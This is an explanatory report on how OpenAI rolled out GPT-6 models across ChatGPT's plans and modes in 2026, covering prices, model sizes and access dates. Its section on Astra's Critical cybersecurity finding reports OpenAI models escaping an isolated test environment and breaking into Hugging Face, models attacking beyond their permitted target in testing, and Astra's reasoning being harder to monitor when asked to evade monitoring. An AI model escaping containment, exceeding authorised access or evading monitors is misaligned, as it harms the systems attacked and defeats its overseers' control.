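# How OpenAI rolled out GPT-6 across ChatGPT's free and paid plans

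## ChatGPT's plans and the GPT-6 models

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6, then the newest generation of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, to users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. It scheduled the rollout to the Free and Go plans to start on 8 October. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the first group got a model called GPT-6 Sol. Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model.

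The release also brought Intelligent UI, which lets ChatGPT build an answer from text, visuals and interactive elements such as calculators. OpenAI used the name GPT-6 for both models, as it had in September for a larger model, GPT-6 Astra. Which of these models a person gets depends on their plan, the part of ChatGPT they are using and, in a company account, what an administrator has switched on.

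### The six plans

A plan is a level of access to ChatGPT. The three Pro prices in the table come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and the Plus price comes from an older OpenAI help page. The Go and Business prices come from Lindy, a software vendor whose 2026 price table matches OpenAI's pages on Plus and Pro. The descriptions of who Free, Go and Plus are for come from OpenAI's *Pricing* page as of June 2026.

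| Plan | US price per month | Intended user | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | People trying ChatGPT out | Possible |
| Go | $8 | People who want longer conversations | Possible |
| Plus | $20 | People with advanced work to do on some days of the week | None |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | People who use the advanced tools all week | None |
| Business | $25 per user, or $20 with annual billing; two users or more | Small teams | None |
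| Enterprise | By agreement with OpenAI's sales staff | Large organisations | None |

When it introduced Go, OpenAI said it would test ads on Free and Go in the United States and keep them off the other four plans. On 16 April OpenAI (2026) began extending the ads to Australia, New Zealand and Canada.

Go subscribers pay, but OpenAI groups them with Free users for almost everything that matters for GPT-6. Both plans have the same small model, Think button, exposure to ads and unlimited text conversation. OpenAI says the $8 buys higher limits on extras such as image generation, file uploads and data analysis. When OpenAI writes that GPT-6 is reaching "eligible paid accounts", it means Plus and above, and this report uses "paid plans" in the same sense from here on.

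The Pro plan comes in three versions, Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500, each named for its monthly price in dollars. They differ mainly in how much use they include. OpenAI introduced Pro 500 on 29 September 2026, eight days before it released GPT-6 in Chat. Pro 500 came with Ultrafast, a faster service for GPT-6 Astra that the cheaper versions lacked at the time. On the same day, OpenAI reopened Pro 200 to new subscribers. Articles from before that date may list only one or two Pro prices.

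Business and Enterprise are plans for organisations. Business requires at least two users, so a freelancer working alone has to choose a personal plan. OpenAI sells Standard and Premium seats on Business, and Premium seats include more use of the agent and coding modes. On Enterprise, administrators choose which models members may use, so access depends less on the subscription than it does on other plans. OpenAI tells members to check the model menu and workspace settings to see what they have. OpenAI also sells an Edu plan to universities and schools, with similar administrator controls, but its note of 7 October lists only the four paid plans in the table.

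### Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna

In OpenAI's model names, the number gives the generation and the word gives the size. The company introduced this scheme on 26 June 2026 with the previous generation, GPT-5.6, and explained it in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Sol was then the flagship, Terra the middle model for everyday work, and Luna the fastest and cheapest.

OpenAI's prices for outside developers give some idea of how far apart its models are. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. A million output tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol, the large model, cost $30, compared with $15 for Terra and $6 for Luna, the small model, which was a fifth of Sol's price. Input prices were in the same proportion. These prices are for GPT-5.6 rather than GPT-6, and ChatGPT subscribers do not pay them.

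OpenAI added Astra to the top of its June scheme when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the model a "generational leap" and suggested that people might come to see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Sol moved down to second place but stayed close behind. OpenAI advertises a later version, GPT-6.1 Sol, as having "near-Astra intelligence" in office tasks, programming and computer use, and charges developers a fifth of Astra's price for it.

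OpenAI updates each model size on its own schedule. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna first appeared in ChatGPT on 22 September, in the modes for agent tasks and coding. GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later. Terra joined on 26 October as GPT-6.1 Terra, and by early December OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol. A higher version number means a newer model, but the newer model may well be smaller, as GPT-6.1 Sol is compared with GPT-6 Astra.

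On paid plans, ChatGPT's menu lists the model for ordinary conversation as "GPT-6", without the word Sol. Free and Go users don't have this entry because OpenAI assigns their model. Two people who both say they are using GPT-6 may therefore be talking to models of different sizes.

### Chat, Work and Codex

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes ChatGPT's three modes. Chat is the familiar one, for questions and quick conversational help. Work is an agent that carries out the steps needed to produce a result the user describes, such as a report or a slide deck. Codex is for software development and can edit a project's files, run tests and use a programmer's tools.

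BYU-Idaho's help page *Chat, Work, and Codex* (2026) turns this into a rule of thumb. Chat is for searches, summaries and short drafts, Work is for documents and spreadsheets that take several steps, and Codex is for real code. The university advised anyone unsure to stay on the web or the phone, where only Chat and Work appeared, to avoid opening the most expensive tool by accident. That advice dates from August. On 29 September OpenAI launched Codex Cloud, which accepts coding tasks from the web and phones and runs them on OpenAI's computers.

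Access to the modes depends only partly on the plan. OpenAI (2026) introduced Work on 9 July, and on the web and on phones it is open only to eligible paid plans. Codex comes with every plan, including Free and Go, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. Those two plans do not include Codex Cloud.

Each mode has its own list of models, and OpenAI can add a model to one list without changing the others, so the same account can have a model in Work but not in Chat. A Plus subscriber, for example, can use GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, in Work and Codex. In Chat, the subscriber gets GPT-6 Sol but not Astra, because Plus does not include the Chat option that runs on Astra.

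| Model | In Chat | In Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | As "GPT-6 Pro", on Pro, Business and Enterprise | From Plus upwards |
| GPT-6 Sol | As "GPT-6", on paid plans | Yes, depending on plan and settings |
| GPT-6 Luna | Assigned to Free and Go on 8 October; not in the menu | Yes, depending on plan and settings |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | From Plus upwards |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | No | From Plus upwards |

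Work and Codex also share a usage allowance, while Chat has its own limits, so a person who has run out in Chat may still have plenty left in Work and Codex, or vice versa. Workspace administrators set the starting model for Chat separately from the one for Work and Codex.

Models with the same name may differ between products. When OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol and Luna into Work and Codex on 22 September, it described them as "separate from the models available in Chat". It had already updated GPT-5.6 Sol specifically for Chat in August to make it more reliable with facts and more focused in its answers. In October, OpenAI gave paid plans a version of GPT-6 Sol in Chat that it had tuned for conversation. A coding test result for "GPT-6 Sol" is therefore weak evidence of how the model performs for a Plus subscriber in Chat.

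GPT-6 Sol reached ChatGPT's Work mode on 22 September and its chat mode on 7 October, so news reports that leave out the mode can seem to contradict each other.

### The Pro plan and GPT-6 Pro

OpenAI uses the word "Pro" for both a subscription and a way of running a model. The Pro plan costs $100, $200 or $500 a month. GPT-6 Pro is an option in Chat for difficult questions and longer tasks, and it runs on GPT-6 Astra.

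The Pro plan and the GPT-6 Pro model don't always go together. A member of a Business workspace can use GPT-6 Pro without buying the Pro plan. A Pro subscriber who leaves the setting at Instant or High is using GPT-6 Sol, the same model that a Plus subscriber gets for a fifth of the price or less. OpenAI also warns in its main help article on the subject, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, that the Pro plan doesn't include unlimited use of GPT-6 Pro.

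That article lists Pro 100, Pro 200, Business and Enterprise as the plans with GPT-6 Pro. It omits Pro 500, almost certainly by mistake, since OpenAI refers elsewhere to a weekly GPT-6 Pro message limit for Pro 500 subscribers. An older option, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, also remains on the menu. OpenAI left GPT-6 Pro unchanged when it began moving Chat to GPT-6.2, so there is no GPT-6.2 Pro.

### Thinking levels, Think and "rolling out"

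Users on paid plans can set a thinking level, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. The levels are Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Free and Go users can press the Think button to get more reasoning on a harder question from the same small model that handles the rest of their conversation. OpenAI announced the slider for the levels and the Think button on 6 August in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

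When GPT-6 is selected, the slider settings from Instant to Extra High all use GPT-6 Sol, with different amounts of reasoning. The Pro setting uses Astra. Plus subscribers can choose settings up to High, while Extra High and Pro require a Pro, Business or Enterprise plan.

OpenAI's own pages conflict on which small model Think uses on the Free and Go plans. The release note of 7 October assigns GPT-6 Luna to both plans. The help article on models, which OpenAI revised in early December, lists the older GPT-5.6 Luna for both everyday answers and Think. The article also describes GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming the default model" for Free and Go, a change OpenAI announced on 6 August. The older name is probably left over from then, but the article repeats it many times and OpenAI has kept editing the page around it, so the conflict is hard to dismiss.

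"Rolling out" means that a release reaches accounts gradually. Access starts on the announced date, but any one user may wait longer. The delay was short for GPT-5.6. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) reported that access opened on 9 July but might take 24 hours to reach everyone. OpenAI also often staggers releases by plan. GPT-6.1 Sol went to Pro users first, then to Plus, Business, Enterprise and Edu.

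A subscriber with full access to GPT-6 could still have seen no change in October when using the older ChatGPT desktop apps for macOS and Windows, because Intelligent UI does not work in them. Enterprise members may also have to wait for an administrator to permit the model. In early December, two months after the announcement, OpenAI was still telling paying users who could not find GPT-6 in the menu that it might not have reached their account yet.

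## How free users got new models before GPT-6

In 2023 OpenAI kept GPT-4 for paying customers, and free users waited 14 months for a comparable model. It then released GPT-4o and GPT-5 to free and paying users on the same day, with lower limits for free users. The wait returned in late 2025, and in 2026 free users began to get smaller models than subscribers did. The one-day wait that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 in October was therefore short by recent standards. The difference in model size also predated GPT-6, since Free and Go users had been using a smaller model for ordinary conversation since August.

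Each date in the table is the day a rollout began. Most come from OpenAI's release notes. The April date for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and Android Authority reported the July date for GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.5 message limits come from OpenAI's help article *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

| Model | Paying users | Free users | Wait | Limits around launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Never; GPT-4o followed on 13 May 2024 | 14 months | Plus: varied with demand, then 40 messages per 3 hours from July 2023 |
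| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 May 2024 | None | Plus: up to 5 times the Free limit |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None | Plus: 3,000 messages a week with GPT-5 Thinking; Free: no number in the release notes |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | Later, no date given | Unknown | No numbers in the release notes |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | None stated | No numbers in the release notes |
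| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 5 May 2026, Instant version only | 12 days | Plus and Go: 160 messages per 3 hours; Free: a variable limit per 5 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026, as Sol | Week of 6 August 2026, as Luna | About 4 weeks | Free and Go: unlimited text from the following week |

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

When OpenAI brought GPT-4 to Plus, it told free users that nothing would change for them. Subscribers had a message cap, which OpenAI at first adjusted with demand and then doubled in July 2023 to 40 messages every three hours. Free users never got GPT-4 itself, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025.

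OpenAI described GPT-4o as having GPT-4-level intelligence at a much higher speed. Free users got the model with a lower message limit than Plus users, who were therefore paying mainly for more messages. From May 2025, free users who reached their limit could continue with GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, but OpenAI still reserved the full-size GPT-4.1 for paying users.

Of these releases, GPT-5 gave free and paid users the most equal access. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI began rolling it out to Free, Plus, Pro and Team (now called Business), before Enterprise and Edu. GPT-5 switched automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning model depending on the question, so free users also got some of the slower reasoning. Subscribers could also choose the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, directly.

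### Free users move to smaller models

OpenAI again started with paying users when it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Pro, Plus, Go and Business users got the model first, and OpenAI said that free and signed-out users would follow.

OpenAI set no such order for GPT-5.2 a month later, but on the same day ChatGPT stopped automatically passing Free and Go users' harder questions to the reasoning model. Those users would get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast version, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it made the change to "maximize choice".

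OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026. On 18 March it gave Free and Go users a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, through the Thinking option in the menu. On higher plans, GPT-5.4 mini was mainly a fallback for people who had used up their GPT-5.4 Thinking allowance.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users on 23 April. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT just got a massive upgrade* noted that the initial rollout excluded free users. They got GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May, when OpenAI made it the default for everyone (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026). The twelve-day wait in the table is therefore for Instant, the fast version. At launch, OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 Thinking only for Plus and above.

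Access was less clear for Go subscribers. OpenAI said they could send 10 Thinking messages every five hours, and its help article listed Go among the plans that could select GPT-5.5 Thinking, which contradicts the launch announcement.

The plans had the same default model but different limits. Plus and Go users could send 160 messages every three hours before ChatGPT moved them to a mini model. Free users had a limit for each five-hour window, but OpenAI didn't publish the number and said it could vary with the market, the state of its systems and the person's own usage. GPT-5.5 Instant could take in 16,000 tokens at once on Free, compared with 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro, so it could use less of a long document or conversation on Free.

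### The change of 6 August 2026

GPT-5.6 reached paid plans on 9 July as Sol. Android Authority reported that Free and Go users would get Terra, but GPT-5.5 Instant remained their default in ordinary conversation until August. The most likely explanation is that they could use Terra in Codex, which comes with every plan.

On Thursday 6 August OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol in Chat, along with the thinking-level slider. Its announcement did not mention Business or Enterprise. Free and Go users were due to move from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna the same week, and to get unlimited text chats and the Think button a week later. On 14 August OpenAI listed Think as available to both Free and Go users on the web.

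The offer covered text only, and OpenAI kept its limits on file uploads, images and other tools. It also made unlimited chats subject to "abuse guardrails", so it could still restrict accounts it judged to be misusing the service. Free users had been dropping to a mini model after reaching their limit. Most could now continue long conversations without waiting for a reset, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* explained.

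The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* differed from OpenAI's account. It described Luna as the new default for all users and put the slider in the following week's release. OpenAI said that Luna was for Free and Go users, and that Plus and Pro users had the slider at once. The article's title also refers to a daily limit, but the old Free limit applied to five-hour windows.

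For subscribers, the update meant that Sol handled both quick and difficult questions. Previously, switching from Instant to deeper reasoning meant switching models, sometimes with a noticeable change in tone. OpenAI also tuned Sol to answer more briefly. It gave an example of this for Sol but not for Luna, the model most of its users were about to receive. In the example, a user asks whether they can cycle across San Francisco after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant replies with a list covering rain, wind, temperature and coastal mist, then warns about surf. Sol answers that the rider should stay dry and recommends a light layer for the wind.

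In *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, the AI news site The Decoder doubted that the slider's five reasoning levels would help people more than ChatGPT's earlier menu of models, which it said they had largely ignored. Choosing a level became more important on 14 September, when OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically switching Plus and Pro users from Instant to deeper reasoning, except for safety purposes. Those subscribers then had to select deeper reasoning themselves, as Free and Go users had since December.

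### What OpenAI's error figures measure

OpenAI supported the August change with an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail. It reported that answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol.

Those percentages are relative, and the announcement did not include the starting error rate, so readers can't tell how often the new models still make errors. If 50 of every 100 GPT-5.5 Instant answers contained at least one error, the number would fall to 19 for Luna and 16 for Sol. If the starting number was 10, it would fall to about 4 for Luna and 3 for Sol.

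Whatever the starting rate, the new free model, Luna, gave a faulty answer about a fifth more often than the new paid model, Sol (38 divided by 32 is roughly 1.19). On this kind of question, the two new models were much closer to each other than either was to GPT-5.5 Instant.

OpenAI's announcement also omitted the number of prompts, who or what graded the answers, and how long each model had to reason. Without the reasoning time, it is unclear whether the Luna figure describes an ordinary free chat or one with Think switched on. OpenAI did not compare the new models with GPT-5.5 Thinking, which Plus and Pro users already had. The test is therefore a better guide to what free users gained than to what subscribers gained on difficult questions.

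The scoring counts an answer with one wrong date the same as an answer with five dangerous mistakes. Length may also have affected the result, because OpenAI had tuned Sol to leave out unnecessary detail, and an answer that makes fewer statements has fewer chances to be wrong. Some of the improvement could therefore come from shorter answers rather than better knowledge, though readers may still benefit from them.

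These figures also can't be meaningfully combined with the ones OpenAI published in May. OpenAI said then that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on prompts in similar fields. That test counted individual false claims, whereas the August test counted answers with any error. The Next Web did not make this distinction when it reported that Luna made 62% fewer factual errors.

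### More chats, smaller model

The Decoder objected that free users were getting more conversation with OpenAI's weakest current model, arguing that small models are generally more error-prone and less reliable. The Think button didn't solve this because it still ran on Luna.

After publication, OpenAI told The Decoder that Luna was better than GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous free default, and that it was "not accurate" to describe free users as restricted to a weaker experience. The site revised its text to acknowledge that the free plan had improved, but stood by its main point that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. It found the difference in quality obvious in its own testing, and worried that many people would never learn of it because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT."

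OpenAI and The Decoder were each right about the comparison they made. OpenAI compared free users in August with those in July, and its error figures support the claim that free users were better off on factual questions. The Decoder compared free users with subscribers. The small gap between Luna and Sol in OpenAI's test weakens The Decoder's objection for factual questions in law, medicine and finance, but the test did not cover long calculations, data analysis or the other tasks where a reasoning model should help most.

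The Decoder gave the example of a data analysis that an earlier Instant model got completely wrong, unlike its larger reasoning counterpart. This is good evidence that free and paying users could get very different results before August, but weaker evidence about Luna, which is a different model and can reason for longer when a user presses Think.

The Decoder was right that free users once had more access. Under GPT-5, ChatGPT automatically sent some of their questions to the main reasoning model. OpenAI's release notes suggest that free users lost that access in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 mini took over the Thinking option. In August, OpenAI confirmed the arrangement and extended it to everyday answers.

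*GPT 5.6 release* (ndurner, 2026), a blog post on the July launch, quotes a description, apparently OpenAI's, that matches Sol to the full-size models of earlier generations and Terra to the "mini" models. Luna, free users' new default, is smaller than Terra. By that scale, it was below the size that OpenAI had previously used as a fallback, though it outperformed the old default in OpenAI's test.

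OpenAI argued for the change mainly as a way to widen access. It said that a billion people were using ChatGPT every week and that removing the text limit would let free users keep asking questions and developing ideas when they needed help. "Access shapes opportunity," OpenAI wrote. This argument is reasonable for someone who used to run out of messages halfway through a job application, but weaker for someone whose problem is too hard for Luna, since unlimited attempts with the same model may not solve it.

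The Next Web raised a different concern about unlimited use, noting that people suing OpenAI had blamed excessive chatbot use for harm to vulnerable users, including minors. It wrote that ChatGPT now had "no off switch for text". OpenAI had announced new training to make the model avoid romantic roleplay with users OpenAI believed were under 18, avoid presenting itself to them as a substitute for real relationships, and encourage them to turn to people they trust. These measures affect what ChatGPT says more than how long someone uses it. Since September 2025, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's have been able to set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but this control doesn't help vulnerable adults.

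### The case for paying for Go

The August change also gave users less reason to pay for Go. The technology site Thurrott argued in *ChatGPT Free Users Can Now Enjoy Unlimited Text Chats* that the main reason to pay $8 a month had been to use the chatbot much more, without needing the newest and best models. With unlimited text on Free, it expected the free plan to be "more than enough for most people".

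OpenAI's description of Go supports this reading. When OpenAI launched the plan in India in August 2025, it listed "more messages" as the first benefit. A year later, Go no longer offered more messages than Free to someone who only typed questions. Thurrott acknowledged that Go still included more voice chats, uploads, images and messages with tools, as well as the longer memory. A student who uploads lecture notes every day might still find that worth $8.

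OpenAI had also been treating Go less like its other paid plans. In November 2025, Go, Plus and Pro subscribers were among the first to get GPT-5.1. The first release of GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, in April 2026, left out Go subscribers, though they could use the model in Codex. By mid-August, they had the same default model and Think button as free users.

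## September 2026: GPT-6 for selected organisations and paying customers

Free and Go users had no GPT-6 model in Chat during September. Paying customers got several that month, at different times and in different modes. OpenAI's launch announcement of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that Astra, the largest model, would go first to a limited set of organisations and "over the coming days" to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, called Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", although most subscribers could not use it yet.

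### How Astra reached each plan

Pro subscribers were especially annoyed because they pay the most and are used to getting new models on launch day, as the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* explained. They posted many complaints in reply to OpenAI employees' launch posts. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the rollout "messy" on 4 September. He hoped people could use Astra over the weekend but would not promise it.

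The wait lasted about a day for most plans. Around midday on 4 September, California time, Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that Pro and Business customers were getting the model before Plus customers, as they had with other new releases. That afternoon, a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra现已登陆ChatGPT Work、Codex及API* (2026), said that Astra was available in Work and Codex to Pro and Enterprise users and to Business users with Premium seats. Developers could use it through the API, OpenAI's interface for building its models into other software. Plus users and the remaining Business users might have to wait several more days.

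Plus and Business users waited only a few hours. By early evening in California, Altman had announced access in Work and Codex for all of them, according to IT之家's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026). The Free Press Journal's article is dated 7 September because the newspaper last updated it that day. All four plans and the API therefore began receiving Astra on 4 September, although individual accounts may have waited longer.

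Enterprise was a partial exception because OpenAI left Astra off by default, so members got it only when an administrator enabled it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers could use the model from 8 September, when AWS published *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

OpenAI compensated paying users with one usage reset for each day they went without Astra, and they could save the resets for later. IT之家 gives 4 September as the first day counted, while Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* gives 3 September. On either count, users who got access on 4 September gained little from the offer.

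### The Critical cybersecurity finding

OpenAI said it was cautious because Astra was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the policy also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

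OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the Critical threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards the model needs, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI itself therefore judged that Astra was safe enough to sell.

OpenAI said on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was. This means that, given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI had never placed a model at this level.

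Its test results support the finding, though Astra was tested without the safeguards that customers get. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Old flaws are a weak test because they may have appeared in a model's training data, so OpenAI built another version from flaws dating from June to August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff of 30 April. Astra scored 39% on that version, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

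The Free Press Journal compared Astra's 100% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5%, but those scores come from different tests. The newer test is better evidence of a jump in ability, and it shows that Astra failed on most of the recent flaws.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Free Press Journal reported that the incident delayed Astra by several weeks while OpenAI rebuilt its safety tools. Axios instead linked the delay to extra testing after the August warning about Astra. Both explanations could be true, because OpenAI based one of Astra's tests on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without the production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

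### Safeguards and early access

Customers got a version of Astra that helped with defensive work, such as reviewing code for security problems and patching them, but refused more advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack for a known flaw. OpenAI also made the model harder to trick into ignoring its rules and gave its misuse monitors more context.

Another set of automatic checks examines Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, and can stop a task that appears unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before Astra continues, while in the API the task stops. OpenAI acknowledged that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of security staff.

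One weakness in this arrangement is that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. Astra still appeared to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, which should make this weakness less serious, and the checks also cover its actions. But OpenAI said that monitoring cannot replace a model that stays within its instructions.

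The organisations that got Astra on 3 September belonged to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity defenders. A launch notice in *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, calls them "enterprises in our Trusted Access Program". One forum member asked how ordinary people could get early access and wished for a lottery.

The refusals applied to the version OpenAI launched on 3 September, so the first organisations apparently had the same restricted model that subscribers got a day later. OpenAI reserved Astra's strongest hacking capabilities for a smaller group. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) describes its members as testers, and Fortune (2026) reported that there would be only a handful of partners.

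OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for more defenders through Daybreak in the following weeks. These defenders would then be able to confirm that a reported flaw was real, analyse malicious software and build tools to detect attacks.

### Safety or computing capacity?

Safety can explain why OpenAI started with organisations it already trusted, but it poorly explains the order that followed. Someone who pays $100 a month is not obviously less likely to misuse Astra than someone who pays $20, and both got it with the same restrictions.

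Limited computing capacity is a more likely explanation for that part of the order. Notebookcheck reported that an OpenAI spokesperson cited capacity and described Astra as a very large model. The API price of $50 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, is consistent with a model that is expensive to run. Starting with Pro and Premium seats would have let OpenAI test demand with fewer customers before adding Plus.

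How much limited capacity shaped the rollout can only be inferred. OpenAI opened Astra to Plus users within hours of warning that it might take days, so any shortage cannot have been severe enough to keep them out of Work and Codex for long. A shortage may have had more effect on how much Astra use each plan included. A commercial motive could also explain why Plus users had to wait, since early access gives people a reason to buy the more expensive plans. Hall's remark that Plus customers usually wait suggests that OpenAI was partly following its usual practice.

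Safety most likely determined the first day of the rollout, and a mixture of capacity and custom the second. None of these reasons required OpenAI to announce the model to everyone before most customers could use it, and Altman had to apologise for the early announcement.

### What Plus subscribers did not get

After the announcement, many Plus subscribers saw no sign of Astra in ChatGPT because their plan did not include GPT-6 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol was still the best model in their Chat menu. Buying extra credits gave them more use of Work and Codex but not earlier access.

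Business also included GPT-6 Pro, and two seats cost $50 a month when billed monthly, half the price of Pro 100. That could suit two colleagues, though the plans had different allowances.

On 9 September OpenAI extended the model choice to ChatGPT Voice, its spoken conversation feature. It said Voice could now use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, depending on the plan, for searches and harder questions. Users chose the model with the same controls as in text chat, so Plus subscribers probably did not get Astra in Voice either.

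Notebookcheck noted on 7 September that OpenAI had not said whether Astra would come to Chat on Plus, and OpenAI did not add it there in the October rollout.

### Smaller models and a larger Pro plan

OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in Work and Codex on 22 September. Anyone who had manually chosen a model in the Codex desktop app kept it, so some people with access to the new models would have noticed no change. At launch, a member of the OpenAI forum had asked whether there would be a GPT-6 Sol in ChatGPT or a GPT-6 Luna in Codex, and another had replied that there was probably "just 'one model' this time around".

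OpenAI did not name the plans that got Sol and Luna that day. Free and Go users could not use Work, so they might have had GPT-6 Luna only in Codex. In mid-October OpenAI still listed GPT-5.6 Terra as their Codex model, but the table covered only the GPT-5.6 family. Free and Go users probably had no GPT-6 model in September, though the 22 September note does not rule out Luna.

GPT-6.1 Sol followed on 29 September, starting with Pro. In *Napomene o izdanju* (2026), the Croatian edition of its product notes, OpenAI recommended the model for repeated, long-running tasks. Developers paid $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for prompts of ordinary length, far less than for Astra. The smaller model may have mattered more than Astra to customers with a lot of routine work.

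The same day's releases widened the difference between Plus and the more expensive plans. Pro 500 came with Ultrafast, which subscribers to the cheaper Pro plans could not unlock by buying credits. OpenAI also introduced dots, agents that run on Astra and continue working between conversations. Dots were available to adults on Pro and on Business Premium seats, but not on Plus. Enterprise had a test version that was off by default, and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait.

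On the day it launched dots, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on them to Astra's system card, which reports the model's safety tests. OpenAI described dots as built on existing model and agent capabilities.

### Who had GPT-6 on 6 October

The table shows availability on the day before GPT-6 Sol arrived in Chat. Dates are when each rollout began, in US time. The entries for GPT-6 Sol and Luna assume that OpenAI's 22 September release covered all the paid plans. OpenAI gave no separate dates for when GPT-6.1 Sol reached plans other than Pro.

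| Plan | GPT-6 in Chat | GPT-6 in Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | None | No access to Work; GPT-6 Luna in Codex unconfirmed |
| Plus | None | Astra from 4 September; Sol and Luna from 22 September; GPT-6.1 Sol after Pro |
| Pro | GPT-6 Pro from 4 September | Astra from 4 September; Sol and Luna from 22 September; GPT-6.1 Sol from 29 September; Astra Ultrafast from 29 September on Pro 500 only |
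| Business | GPT-6 Pro from 4 September | Astra from 4 September, Premium seats first; Sol and Luna from 22 September; GPT-6.1 Sol after Pro |
| Enterprise, where administrators allowed it | GPT-6 Pro from 4 September | Astra from 4 September, or 3 September for selected organisations; Sol and Luna from 22 September; GPT-6.1 Sol after Pro |

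## 7 and 8 October 2026: which plan got which model, and where

OpenAI began offering GPT-6 for everyday conversation in ChatGPT on 7 October to paid plans other than Go, and scheduled Free and Go for the next day. This was the first GPT-6 model in Chat for Free, Go and Plus users. Users on the other plans had been able to choose GPT-6 Pro since early September.

The table combines the 7 October release note with OpenAI's help article on models, which describes the thinking levels and what administrators control. Edu, the plan for universities and schools, has its own row because the release note doesn't mention it.

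| Plan | Rollout start | Model in Chat | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 8 October | GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI assigns the model; its help pages in December name GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Go | 8 October | GPT-6 Luna | Same as Free |
| Plus | 7 October | GPT-6 Sol | Thinking levels up to High |
| Pro | 7 October | GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level | All thinking levels |
| Business | 7 October | GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level | All thinking levels; administrators may restrict models |
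| Enterprise | 7 October | GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level | All thinking levels; depends on administrators' settings |
| Edu | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

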